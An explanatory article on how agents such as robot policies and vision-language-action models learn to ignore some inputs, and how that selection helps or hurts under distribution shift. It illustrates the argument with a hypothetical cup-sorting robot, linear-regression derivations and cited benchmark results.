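# How training-time input selection affects agent performance under distribution shift

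## What it means for an agent to select its inputs

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a computer-controlled robot arm or a program that plays a video game. Input selection is any process that makes an agent's behaviour depend on only some of the information it receives. Most agents receive more than they need. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that perceives furniture, people, background sounds, lighting, temperature and floor texture, though only some of these matter for its job. Ignoring the others can make the job easier to learn. But problems can arise under distribution shift, when the agent works in conditions that differ from those of its training. An input that it rightly ignored in training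 may begin to matter, and one it relied on may change, become misleading or disappear.

### How an agent learns to act

An agent repeatedly receives an observation, uses its policy to choose an action, and carries that action out. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Each action changes the surroundings, which changes the next observation. Often the surroundings also return a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes agents trained on a car-racing game. The observation is a picture of the car and the track, and the action is three numbers, for steering, acceleration and braking. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and each new tile of track earns 1,000/n points, where n is the number of tiles, so an agent that covers the whole track in 800 steps scores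 1,000 − 80 = 920.

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with no knowledge of how its surroundings work and improves by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. It acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot by hand or by remote control, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. This needs no reward, and many current robot policies are trained this way. Both methods test a policy only in the situations that happened to occur during training.

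A robot arm might be told to put a cup on one of two targets, left or right. One camera views the table from a fixed stand, and another is mounted on the robot's wrist. Sensors measure the joint angles and how far the gripper is open; roboticists call such readings of the robot's own body proprioception. A microphone picks up the person's spoken instruction. Each of these sources is an input channel.

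The cup robot is invented but fairly realistic. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements. In its simulation experiments, *VLA-0* (2025) used one image from a third-person camera, one from a wrist camera, and a written instruction such as "put the banana on the plate". *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gives the general form as a = π(o, ℓ), where o contains the current camera frames and sometimes proprioception, ℓ is the instruction, and a is a list of numbers such as joint velocities. The observation o changes at every step, while ℓ stays the same until the job is over.

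### Ignoring an input, strictly and by degrees

Write everything the policy receives as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one entry for each input. The policy π ignores input i if π(x) = π(x′) for every x and x′ that differ in entry i and nowhere else. To check whether the cup robot ignores its instruction, hold the pictures and joint readings fixed and swap "left" for "right". If the movement stays the same in every such comparison, the robot ignores the instruction. (For a policy that picks its actions partly at random, the comparison is between the probabilities of the actions.)

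The condition that nothing else differs matters. Suppose that in training, blue cups always went left and white cups always went right. A robot that steers by colour alone will still move differently under different instructions, because each instruction comes with a different cup. You can see that the word has no effect only when a blue cup is paired with the word "right", and that combination never occurred in training.

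A policy can ignore an input that the task requires, or depend on one that the task does not require. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) defines when a task does not require a group of variables. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterward. The variables are "policy irrelevant" at s if one action has the highest Q\* in s and in every situation that differs from s only in those variables. Senapati and Hanna use a stricter definition, in which an irrelevant variable must affect neither the reward nor how the relevant variables change. Jong and Stone also point out that if two variables always carry the same information, each is irrelevant given the other, although the pair is not. For example, a cup robot with two equally good cameras needs only one of them, and the task does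 not determine which.

Few trained networks satisfy the strict definition, since every input usually has at least a small effect on the output. A graded version measures how much the action changes, which mathematicians call influence. For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (2023) defines the influence of a variable as the probability that flipping it changes the result, with all combinations of inputs equally likely. For functions with numerical values, *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (2016) uses ½·E[(f(x) − f(x′))²], where x′ is x with the inputs in question redrawn at random and E denotes the average.

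Suppose the cup robot outputs −1 for the left target and +1 for the right. One training cup in ten was grey, and grey cups went left or right equally often. The robot learned to follow the instruction for grey cups and to go by colour for the rest. For a grey cup, redrawing the instruction changes the output by 2 half the time, so the influence is ½ · ½ · 4 = 1. For a blue or white cup, the influence is 0. The average over the training cups is 0.1.

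That figure depends on the training cups as much as on the policy. The same robot has an influence of 1 in a kitchen with only grey cups. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) includes the probability distribution over inputs in its definition of influence. Because the measure is an average, it can also be tiny for an input that rarely matters but matters a great deal when it does, such as a shout of "stop".

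### Forms of selection

The simplest form of input selection is a designer's decision to leave out a sensor. If an engineer never connects the wrist camera to the policy, the cup robot ignores that camera in the strict sense. Designers sometimes use a procedure to help them choose. *Multi-expert synthesis for versatile locomotion and manipulation skills* tested the relevance of a long list of candidate variables for a four-legged robot and found that joint velocity, joint torque and the force at the end-effectors were the least relevant to locomotion. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that a permanently discarded input may hold information that other tasks require. It also describes a milder rule from a system called AC-VLA, which drops the wrist camera's image only while the gripper is closed.

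An agent can also learn which inputs to use during training, through one fixed mask. A mask is a set of weights, usually between 0 and 1, that multiply the inputs to pass or suppress them. Senapati and Hanna attach an adjustable number θᵢ to each variable xᵢ and feed the policy σ(θᵢ)·xᵢ instead of xᵢ, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every θᵢ starts at zero, so every input starts at half strength, and reinforcement learning adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. In the cup robot, the weight of a room thermometer might fall towards 0 and that of the gripper sensor rise towards 1. After training, both weights would stay the same whatever the cameras showed.

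Such a mask is soft, meaning it can partially suppress an input, whereas a hard mask either passes or blocks it. On a simulated reaching task, all but two of Senapati and Hanna's mask weights ended at 0 or 1. On a swimming task, the weights stayed between 0 and 1, though the relevant variables still had higher weights than the irrelevant ones. A low weight does not necessarily mean that the output depends little on that input. In the linear model that Senapati and Hanna analyse, an input d contributes w·σ(θ)·d to the output, where σ(θ) is the mask weight. If the mask weight is 0.05 and w is 20, they multiply to 1 and d is not reduced at all.

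A fixed mask suits an input that is never useful. The cup robot can ignore its instruction while reaching for the cup, but needs it once the cup is in the gripper. Jong and Stone studied the same pattern in a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is aboard. When the passenger was waiting at one corner, their statistical test accepted the hypothesis that the destination was irrelevant on every square. When the passenger was in the taxi, the test rejected that hypothesis on all but four squares, where driving north is right for every destination.

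For tasks like these, the mask has to depend on the current observation. An agent's selector is the part that computes which inputs to use. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) writes the common design as π(M(s) ⊙ s) and proposes an alternative to it. In the common design, the selector M takes in the whole image s and computes a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The agent multiplies each pixel by its value (⊙) and passes the result to the policy π. A pixel with a mask value of 0 can still affect the action, because M takes in that pixel too and may change the mask elsewhere in response, so masking an input at one moment is weaker than ignoring it.

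*Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Seeker, a robot system that selects a region of the image instead of weighting pixels. Starting from the task and the state of the arm and gripper, Seeker attends to the fixed camera's image three times. It then keeps the fewest image patches that together hold more than 80% of the final attention and crops the image to a box around them. In a simulated coffee-making task, the box moves as the work proceeds.

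Tang and colleagues' car-racing agent selects its inputs more strictly. It shrinks each picture to 96 by 96 pixels and divides it into 529 overlapping patches. The agent splits one vote per patch among all the patches, using a learned measure of how well they match, and keeps only the ten with the most votes. It then passes only the positions of those ten to a small network that drives the car. Most of the selected patches lie along the edge of the road and shift towards the bend before the car turns. A cup robot built this way might keep only a few patches around the cup and the two targets.

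### Selection without a mask

An ordinary network with every input connected and no mask can also finish training with almost no dependence on one of its inputs. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace this to the way people collect robot demonstrations. An operator repeats one task in one scene, so the instruction can be inferred from the scene. The researchers express the consequence as a bound, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share beyond what the scene v already provides. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. For the cup robot's training data, the right side averages 0.1 bits, because only the grey cups leave any uncertainty, at one bit each.

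Lian and colleagues tested how well a robot policy could perform using only images by training one without instructions on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. On the Object tasks, where each scene is paired with one task, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a policy that had the instructions. On the Goal tasks, where the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer allows several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

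This shows when a policy could ignore the instruction without doing worse. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested whether trained policies do ignore it by giving an empty instruction to policies trained with full ones. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 100% to 96% on the Object tasks and from 98% to 12% on the Goal tasks, much as the bound would suggest. But SmolVLA's fell from 89.2% to zero on the same Object tasks, where the picture would have been enough. The bound limits what a network can learn about the instruction from the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore the text.

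A model can also react to an empty instruction without following a full one. A third model, π0.5, dropped from 91% to 31.6% on the Object tasks without its instruction, but when told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. A simple classifier identified which kind of instruction each of the language-using models had received from the model's internal signals, with over 99% accuracy. That information had little effect on what the robot did, and the definition of ignoring concerns only the robot's behavior.

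An experiment in *LA4VLA* (2026) closely resembles the cup robot case. It gave a robot arm two instructions for movements in opposite directions. With the usual pictures, the arm's paths diverged as they should. When the picture came from the opposite movement, the arm tended to follow the picture instead of the instruction. The input that a model underuses depends on the kind of model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to underuse the image when answering questions, while audio language models tend to underuse the voice.

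### Compression, active sensing and attention

Compression also reduces a policy's input, but by combining variables. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) distinguishes choosing a subset of the original variables, which makes sense where measurements are expensive to take or store, from constructing new features, for example as weighted sums of the originals. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the modern version of feature construction, in which a learned function condenses the observations so far into a compact representation and the policy acts on that. If the cup robot reduces a picture to thirty numbers, each a blend of all the pixels, it has compressed the picture without selecting anything, and a change to any pixel may still change the action. If the blend gives some pixels zero weight,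 the robot has both compressed the picture and selected among its pixels.

In active sensing, the agent moves the sensor to change which observations it receives, as when a cup robot turns its wrist to get a better view of the left target. Selection concerns how the agent uses observations it has already received. Zhuang and colleagues similarly distinguish steering a camera from picking regions within a fixed camera's view.

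Attention weights are the numbers many networks use to combine their inputs, but they do not necessarily show everything the agent uses. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) trained the car-racing agent from scratch on a background of pure noise. The agent got round the track, though not very well, while attending only to patches of noise. It seemed to infer where the lane was from how many of the chosen patches lay on each side of the screen, so the road still guided the car despite receiving no attention.

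### The cup robot after training

The cup robot that sorts by colour does well in its training kitchen. Blue cups go left there, white cups go right, and the spoken instructions agree, so no score from that kitchen would distinguish it from a robot that follows the instructions. But it will put a blue cup on the left even when someone says "right". The same robot may also have learned to ignore the colour of the wall, which protects it when the owner repaints the kitchen. A camera can also fail, or an unfamiliar tablecloth can disrupt the selector. The question is which selections learned in training still work after such changes, how the others fail, and whether a designer who has seen only the training kitchen can tell them apart or train the robot so that fewer fail.

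## What ignoring inputs gains during training

An agent that ignores useless inputs tends to learn faster, for two reasons. First, it needs fewer examples to tell real relationships from accidental ones. This statistical gain shrinks as data accumulate. Second, useless inputs can slow optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, even with unlimited examples. The two effects usually occur together in practice. McKee (2025), in *A Method of Selective Attention for Reservoir Based Agents*, found that useless inputs slow deep reinforcement learning considerably and that a learned mask speeds it up again. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, is simple enough to show each effect alone.

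### Fewer inputs need fewer examples

Suppose the number to predict is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the program estimates the d weights from n examples by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on those examples. The excess error is the average squared difference between the program's prediction and the best possible one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, restate a classical formula for its expected value when n > d + 1:

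excess error = σ² · d / (n − d − 1)

The true weights do not appear in the formula, so an input whose true weight is zero adds as much excess error as any other. Noise in the examples gives such an input a small weight, and the input's fluctuations then add error to every later prediction. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, five inputs give an excess error of 5/94, or about 0.05, and 45 inputs give 45/54, or about 0.83. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 0.005 and 0.047. Using 45 inputs still gives about nine times the excess error of using five, but the difference is now small compared with the noise.

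Normally distributed inputs are close to the most favourable case. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proved that no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every possible set of true weights, whatever distribution the inputs have. For 45 inputs and 100 examples, this limit is 0.80σ².

With little data, it can even pay to drop an input that is slightly useful. Let B be the variance of the part of the signal that is lost when the program keeps only r of the d inputs. The lost part then acts as extra noise. Sudjianto and Burakov show that the smaller set still gives the lower error if B < σ²(d − r)/(n − d − 1). Suppose the program keeps 5 of 45 inputs and the other 40 together carry a signal with variance 0.1, a tenth of the noise. Dropping them helps with fewer than 446 examples and hurts with more:

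| Examples | Keep all 45 | Keep 5, the other 40 useless | Keep 5, the other 40 slightly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| 446 | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.106 |

An agent that does best by ignoring an input early in training may need that input later, even if its environment stays the same.

All of this assumes that someone has picked a good set of inputs. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) shows that ignoring inputs at random can be worse than keeping them all. In one of its examples, 100 inputs each carry some signal and there are only 40 training examples. The expected error grows as the program uses more randomly chosen inputs and becomes infinite when their number is close to 40. It then falls again if the program picks the smallest weights that fit the examples exactly. Using all 100 inputs gives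 a total squared error of about 0.67, against 1.04 for using none, and no random subset does better than the full set. When the program instead adds inputs in order of their true usefulness, the best number is at most 40.

The formulas also assume that the inputs were chosen before the program saw the data, whereas a learned mask has to choose them using the same examples. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, tested a learned mask in imitation learning. Their mask is a constant matrix that multiplies the robot's inputs. The weights in each row sum to one, so raising the weight of one input lowers the others, and the mask is trained only to reduce the mismatch between the robot's actions and the demonstrated ones. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a green block among four blocks of other colours. The masked policy succeeded more often than the alternatives even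 in the scene where the demonstrations were collected. They suggest this may be because the blocks start in random places, so each attempt presents a combination of distractor positions that the robot has never seen. But they also warn that in a small dataset, irrelevant inputs may correlate with the actions by accident, and the mask may then keep them. This makes a learned mask least reliable on small datasets, where ignoring irrelevant inputs would bring the largest statistical gain.

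### When leaving out a variable costs nothing

In regression, an input is useless if its true weight is zero and it is unrelated to the inputs that matter. An agent needs a stricter test, because a variable that doesn't affect the current reward may affect a later one. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) gives a definition by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, under which irrelevant variables never influence the reward or the relevant variables. The relevant variables are those that affect the reward, those that affect these variables, and so on until no new ones turn up, and the agent can ignore the rest.

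For the cup robot, the reward depends on the instruction and the cup's final position, which depends on the arm and gripper. The colour of the wall never affects the reward, but the battery's charge does if a weak battery slows the arm, even though the robot isn't rewarded directly for staying charged.

Written out, let x be the variables the agent keeps, y the ones it drops, a the action, r the reward and x′ the next value of x. Dropping y costs nothing if

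r(x, y, a) = r(x, a) and P(x′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a).

The proof works backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the best achievable reward depends on x alone, by the first equation. With two steps left, it depends on the current reward and the probabilities of the next x, and neither involves y. The same argument extends to any number of steps. The proof assumes that the agent observes x in full. If something blocks the camera's view of the cup, the cup's shadow on the wall becomes useful evidence, even though the shadow affects neither the cup nor the reward.

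A weaker condition for dropping a variable may be enough for acting well but not for learning to do so. Under Jong and Stone's "policy irrelevance", a variable can be dropped if some optimal policy doesn't need it. They give a two-step task in which dropping such a variable makes the agent learn the wrong policy. One first action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can get 1 more. The other gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the agent can get 3. The variable y distinguishes these two states. An optimal policy doesn't need y, because it can always start with the action that gives no immediate reward and then take one fixed action. But an agent that learns without y treats the two states as the same, so it estimates the same future reward after either first action and chooses the one that gives 1 immediately.

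When the stricter condition holds, the saving can be large. If an agent stores a separate value for every situation and action, each irrelevant yes-or-no variable doubles the size of its table. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich counted the values needed for the simulated taxi task that Jong and Stone later used. Ordinary learning needs 3,000 values. MAXQ, his method of splitting a task into subtasks, needs 14,000 if every subtask takes account of every variable, but only 632 if he applies five conditions for leaving values out. The first of these is a version of the stricter condition that applies to a single subtask. In his experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than the ordinary method when it left these values out, but more slowly when it kept them.

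### Why a useless input slows learning even with unlimited data

Senapati and Hanna separate optimisation from statistics by analysing the average update, as if every training step used infinitely many examples. The target is y = mx + c, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A distractor d is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to y. At each step, gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average squared error, with step size α.

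Without the distractor, the prediction is w₀ + w₁x and the updates are

w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ − c)
w₁ ← w₁ − α(w₁ − m)

Every step removes the same fraction α of what is still wrong with each weight. With the distractor, the prediction becomes w₀ + w₁x + w₂d. The update for w₁ stays the same, and the other two are

w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)
w₂ ← w₂ − α(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2)

The 1/2 is the average of d and the 1/3 is the average of d². The right answer is w₀ = c and w₂ = 0. But if the weights start at zero, with c = 1 and α = 0.01, the first step takes w₀ to 0.01 and w₂ to 0.005. The useless input gains weight because d is positive on average, so raising w₂ increases the predictions much as raising w₀ does, and later steps have to bring w₂ back to 0.

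Errors in w₀ and w₂ take a long time to correct. They shrink together, at rates given by the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3), which are about 1.27 and 0.066. Without the distractor, both rates are 1. The slow rate applies when w₂ is too high by 1.87 for every 1 by which w₀ is too low. Since d averages 1/2, these two errors nearly cancel, so the prediction error is small and gradient descent makes only small updates. At α = 0.01, removing 99% of the error takes about 460 steps without the distractor and about 7,000 in the slow combination with it. Because the errors nearly cancel, they also have little effect on predictions while d stays between 0 and 1. They would have a much larger effect if d later moved to around 5.

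The slowdown in this example depends heavily on how the distractor is scaled. If d ran from −1/2 to 1/2, its average would be zero and the two updates would no longer affect each other. The constant w₀ would then converge as fast as it does without a distractor, and a w₂ that started at zero would stay there. A w₂ that started elsewhere would still shrink slowly towards zero, at a rate of 1/12, unless d were also rescaled to a variance of 1. Engineers often centre and rescale inputs, and in this linear problem doing so removes the slowdown completely. *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, an analysis of learning time in a simple neural network, gives a more general theoretical justification for centring.

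Senapati and Hanna's alternative is to learn a mask. The prediction becomes w₀ + w₁σ(θ₁)x + w₂σ(θ₂)d, where σ(θ) is the mask weight and every θ starts at zero. Write g for σ(θ₂), and G for w₀/2 + w₂g/3 − c/2, the average of the prediction error times d. Then

w₂ ← w₂ − αgG
θ₂ ← θ₂ − αw₂g(1 − g)G

If w₂ and G have the same sign, the distractor adds to the error and its mask weight falls. If their signs differ, the mask weight rises. Senapati and Hanna point out that the signs typically agree when the distractor contributes a lot to the prediction, so the updates tend to suppress it without anyone labelling it as useless.

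In this linear model, though, the distractor drops out because w₂ goes to zero, and the mask barely closes. The two updates imply that for small steps, θ₂ + e^θ₂ − w₂²/2 stays constant during training. In Senapati and Hanna's simulations, w₂ starts between −0.71 and 0.71 and ends at zero, which leaves the final mask weight between 0.47 and 0.50.

The mask helps mainly because it starts half closed. This halves the distractor's contribution and makes its effective weight, w₂g, change at about a quarter of the speed, so the distractor absorbs less of the constant c. When training starts from zero with c = 1, the squared error due to w₀ and w₂ after 1,000 steps is about 0.004 without a mask and 0.0008 with one. The mask also slows the removal of any weight the distractor gained, so the unmasked model has the lower error after roughly 2,700 steps, but by then both errors are below 0.001. In simulations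 from 50 random starts, Senapati and Hanna found that the masked model converged faster and more steadily.

### Forty distractors in twelve control tasks

The linear model is relevant to reinforcement learning because many agents have both a policy network, called the actor, and a second network, called the critic, which predicts future reward and so solves a series of regression problems. Senapati and Hanna tested the critic's task separately, in a small artificial world with one relevant variable and 20 irrelevant ones. The masked network estimated action values significantly more accurately in most of the 20 states they checked.

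Their main experiment used 12 tasks in which a simulated body has to walk, run, hop, swim, reach or turn an object. They added 40 distractors to the variables each task needs. Twenty were random noise around fixed offsets. The other 20 were fixed linear functions of the agent's latest action, so they correlated with its behavior, but they didn't affect the body or the reward. All 40 satisfied the condition for harmless omission by construction.

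The study trained agents with three standard algorithms, SAC, TD3 and PPO, and compared three versions of each. One received every variable, one received every variable through a mask, and an "oracle" received only the relevant ones. Averaged over the tasks and ten random seeds, agents given every variable did worse than the oracle under all three algorithms, and the mask closed much of the gap. On a task where a one-legged body has to stand, SAC's mask separated the relevant variables sharply from the distractors, while the weights in PPO's mask stayed diffuse.

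More elaborate methods did no better than the simple mask. CBM, which builds models of the surroundings to identify which variables matter, performed nearly as well as the mask on the two bodies used in its original tests, but much worse over the full set of 12 tasks. MaDi, whose mask depends on the current observation, matched the fixed mask under TD3 and did worse under SAC.

Whether agents learned depended on which losses adjusted the mask. They learned equally well when only the actor's loss (the quantity its training reduces) adjusted it and when only the critic's did. With SAC, they also learned when each network had its own mask. But when both losses adjusted one shared mask, the mask weights became useless and the agents earned almost no reward. Senapati and Hanna infer that the two losses pull the mask in conflicting directions. A mask can therefore fail during training, even when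 the inputs never change.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from faster optimisation. The distractors had random offsets, so their averages were generally not zero, which causes trouble in the linear model. But Senapati and Hanna did not compare the mask with centring and rescaling the inputs. McKee compared a mask with layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network and can also learn to shrink useless inputs. A mask computed with many additional parameters trained much faster, which suggests that in deep networks a mask can do more than correct the scale.

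Senapati and Hanna's scores also mix learning speed with robustness. They tested the SAC and TD3 agents in a separate copy of each task, with newly drawn offsets and newly drawn functions of the action. An agent that had learned to rely on the old distractors would score lower there even if it had learned quickly. The PPO scores come from the training runs themselves and follow the same ordering, so slower learning must account for at least part of the gap.

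Those redrawn distractors were the only change the agents faced. They came from the same family as the training distractors and were just as irrelevant, so the test could only reward ignoring them. No variable that the mask had suppressed became relevant. If one had, the agent would have had to relearn through a nearly closed mask, where the factor g(1 − g) makes the updates very small.

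## How later inputs can differ from those in training

Senapati and Hanna changed only inputs that their agents were right to ignore. A robot in use can meet other changes, such as a bumped camera, a worn motor or a new request from its owner. Whether an input selection still works after a change depends partly on where the change starts and partly on which inputs the policy uses.

### Five places where a change can start

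Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one step of interaction with five variables: the state s of the surroundings, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. Their joint probability is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

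This assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the reward depends only on those three. Each factor comes from a rule that can change:

- Starting state, p(s₀): the cups begin on a different part of the table, or the wall has a new colour. This factor applies only at the start of an attempt, since each later state comes from the step before.
- Observation mechanism, p(o | s): the same scene produces a different picture because someone moved the camera.
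- Policy implementation, p(a | s, o): an engineer rounds the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, and the robot chooses differently from the same observation.
- Transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a): a worn motor moves the arm less far for the same command.
- Reward, p(r | s, a, s′): the owner starts to penalise noise, so the same movement earns less.

In this scheme, an agent undergoes distribution shift when at least one of these rules changes in situations that actually arise. Different data alone are not enough. If obstacles always move one cell per step, the agent sees something new at every step without any shift, but the transition dynamics shift if the obstacles start moving two cells.

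A shift can also leave the observations looking normal. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, and the camera mirrors the scene. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so it cannot detect the shift from its observations until it moves.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

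Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict an answer y from an input x, has an older pair of terms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_later(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_later(y | x)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. Under concept shift, the answer itself changes:

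P_train(y | x) ≠ P_later(y | x)

*Shift Happens* (2021) explains that concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

For an agent, y can stand for the best action. If the observation shows everything that matters, a new arrangement of cups is covariate shift. A mirrored camera causes concept shift, because the same picture now requires the opposite movement. New dynamics or a new reward can also cause concept shift.

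Selecting which inputs an agent uses can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose every blue cup in training came with the instruction "left", and later half of them come with "right". The best action for each combination of colour and instruction stays the same, and only the frequencies of the combinations change, which is covariate shift. But for a robot that uses colour alone, the probability that "right" is correct for a blue cup has risen from 0 to 1/2, which is concept shift. No rule based on colour can now be correct for more than half of the blue cups. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines the general question of whether covariate shift remains covariate shift when the inputs carry less information.

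### What a change does to an agent that has selected

The same change in inputs can ruin one policy's performance without harming another's, so classifying the change also requires knowing which parts of the input the policy uses.

| Change | Example for the cup robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An ignored input changes | The owner repaints the wall, whose colour the robot ignores | The robot works as before |
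| A relied-on input changes in range or appearance | Someone bumps the fixed camera, so cups appear elsewhere in the picture | The robot may reach for the wrong place |
| A relied-on input disappears | The fixed camera fails | The robot succeeds only if it can manage with its other inputs |
| A shortcut cue separates from the right action | The owner says "right" about a blue cup | The robot goes by colour and puts the cup on the left |
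| An ignored input becomes relevant | All the training cups were empty, so the robot ignores what is in them, and now one holds tea | The robot tilts the cup and spills the tea |

The top row shows the main benefit of selection under distribution shift. The robot ignores information in both the blue cup and tea cases. With the blue cup, training could have taught it to follow the instruction, which was already a correct guide in the training kitchen and which the grey cups showed to matter. With the tea, nothing in training connected a cup's contents to the right movement, so a better way of learning from the same data would not have prevented the spill.

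Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, altered the robot's hardware while keeping the LIBERO tasks the same. Their results suggest that changing an input can be harmless if the policy ignores it. Average success across eight policies was 93.1% with moderate noise in the hand position reported to the policy, and 93.2% without noise. Corrupting the reading completely made no difference to OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks. But when they fed the noise to the arm's controller, so that the arm itself moved wrongly, an error of 2 cm cut that policy's success from 96% to 47%. They infer that the policies locate the arm from camera images.

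*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a similar test. With noise added to the reported hand position, seven policies kept an average of 39% of their normal success, and none kept much more than half. Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, but each used its own noise settings and its own software to connect the policies to the simulator. Either difference could explain the conflict, so one group's finding that a policy ignores an input may not hold in another group's setup.

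Losing an input can be less damaging when another one carries similar information. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black image. Three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on inputs where a shortcut cue no longer matched the right action. They trained it on two groups of tasks, one shown only from camera positions on the left and the other only from the right, and then swapped the views. The policy never completed the task it was told to do, and it often did the task paired with that view in training. Unfamiliar images alone would not explain why it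 carried out the wrong task so competently.

When an object moves, an agent may need information that it didn't need in training. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects on the table hardly affected five of their ten policies, but performance dropped significantly when the target object was somewhere new. They suggest that the policies had memorised where the targets usually lay. If so, a policy could succeed in training without using the image to locate the target, and needed to do so only once the target moved.

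### Shift from outside and states the agent reaches itself

An agent can encounter unfamiliar inputs even if all five rules stay the same. Suppose the gripper comes down directly over the cup in every demonstration. If the trained robot drifts slightly to one side, its wrist camera shows a view that no demonstration contains. Its next movement may be worse, and such errors can compound over many steps.

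Many researchers call this distribution shift too, because the states the policy visits differ from those in its data. Wibowo and colleagues classify it as a gap in data coverage, since the surroundings, the sensors and the way the policy runs are unchanged. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because letting the robot practise in the same kitchen, with someone correcting it, can fill in the missing states but gives it no experience of a bumped camera. An engineer can look for coverage gaps by running the finished policy in the unchanged training kitchen, where a failure cannot be due to an outside change.

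An outside change can also push the agent into states its training data did not cover. Cui and colleagues rotated the direction of the robot arm's commanded movements, as a calibration error would. Any given arrangement still looks the same to the camera, but the arm ends up in different places. Averaged over five sizes of error, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 75.1%.

### Surviving one change and failing another

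Wibowo and colleagues tested all five kinds of shift in the same simulated 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid ten obstacles. The agent sees only the cells around it. They compared three reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn from recent attempts. After 250 episodes they changed one rule, and the agents kept learning for another 150.

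The starting point moved from the bottom of the grid to the right side. The observed view shifted by one cell in both directions. Rounding the network's outputs changed the policy implementation. The obstacles, which had been still, began to move one cell per step. The reward for reaching the goal fell from 10 to 1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The table gives average success rates over five runs, in percent:

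| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| After: starting state | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| After: observation mechanism | 44 | 56 | 76 |
| After: policy implementation | 87 | 82 | 81 |
| After: transition dynamics | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| After: reward | 75 | 63 | 68 |

DQN lost 52 points under the shifted view and PPO lost none, while with moving obstacles PPO lost 27 points and DQN lost 16. No algorithm ranked first for every kind of shift, either on this measure or on the shift adaptation score, which also includes recovery. But several differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The figures also combine how well an agent tolerated the change with how much it relearned afterwards, and PPO was still improving when the change came.

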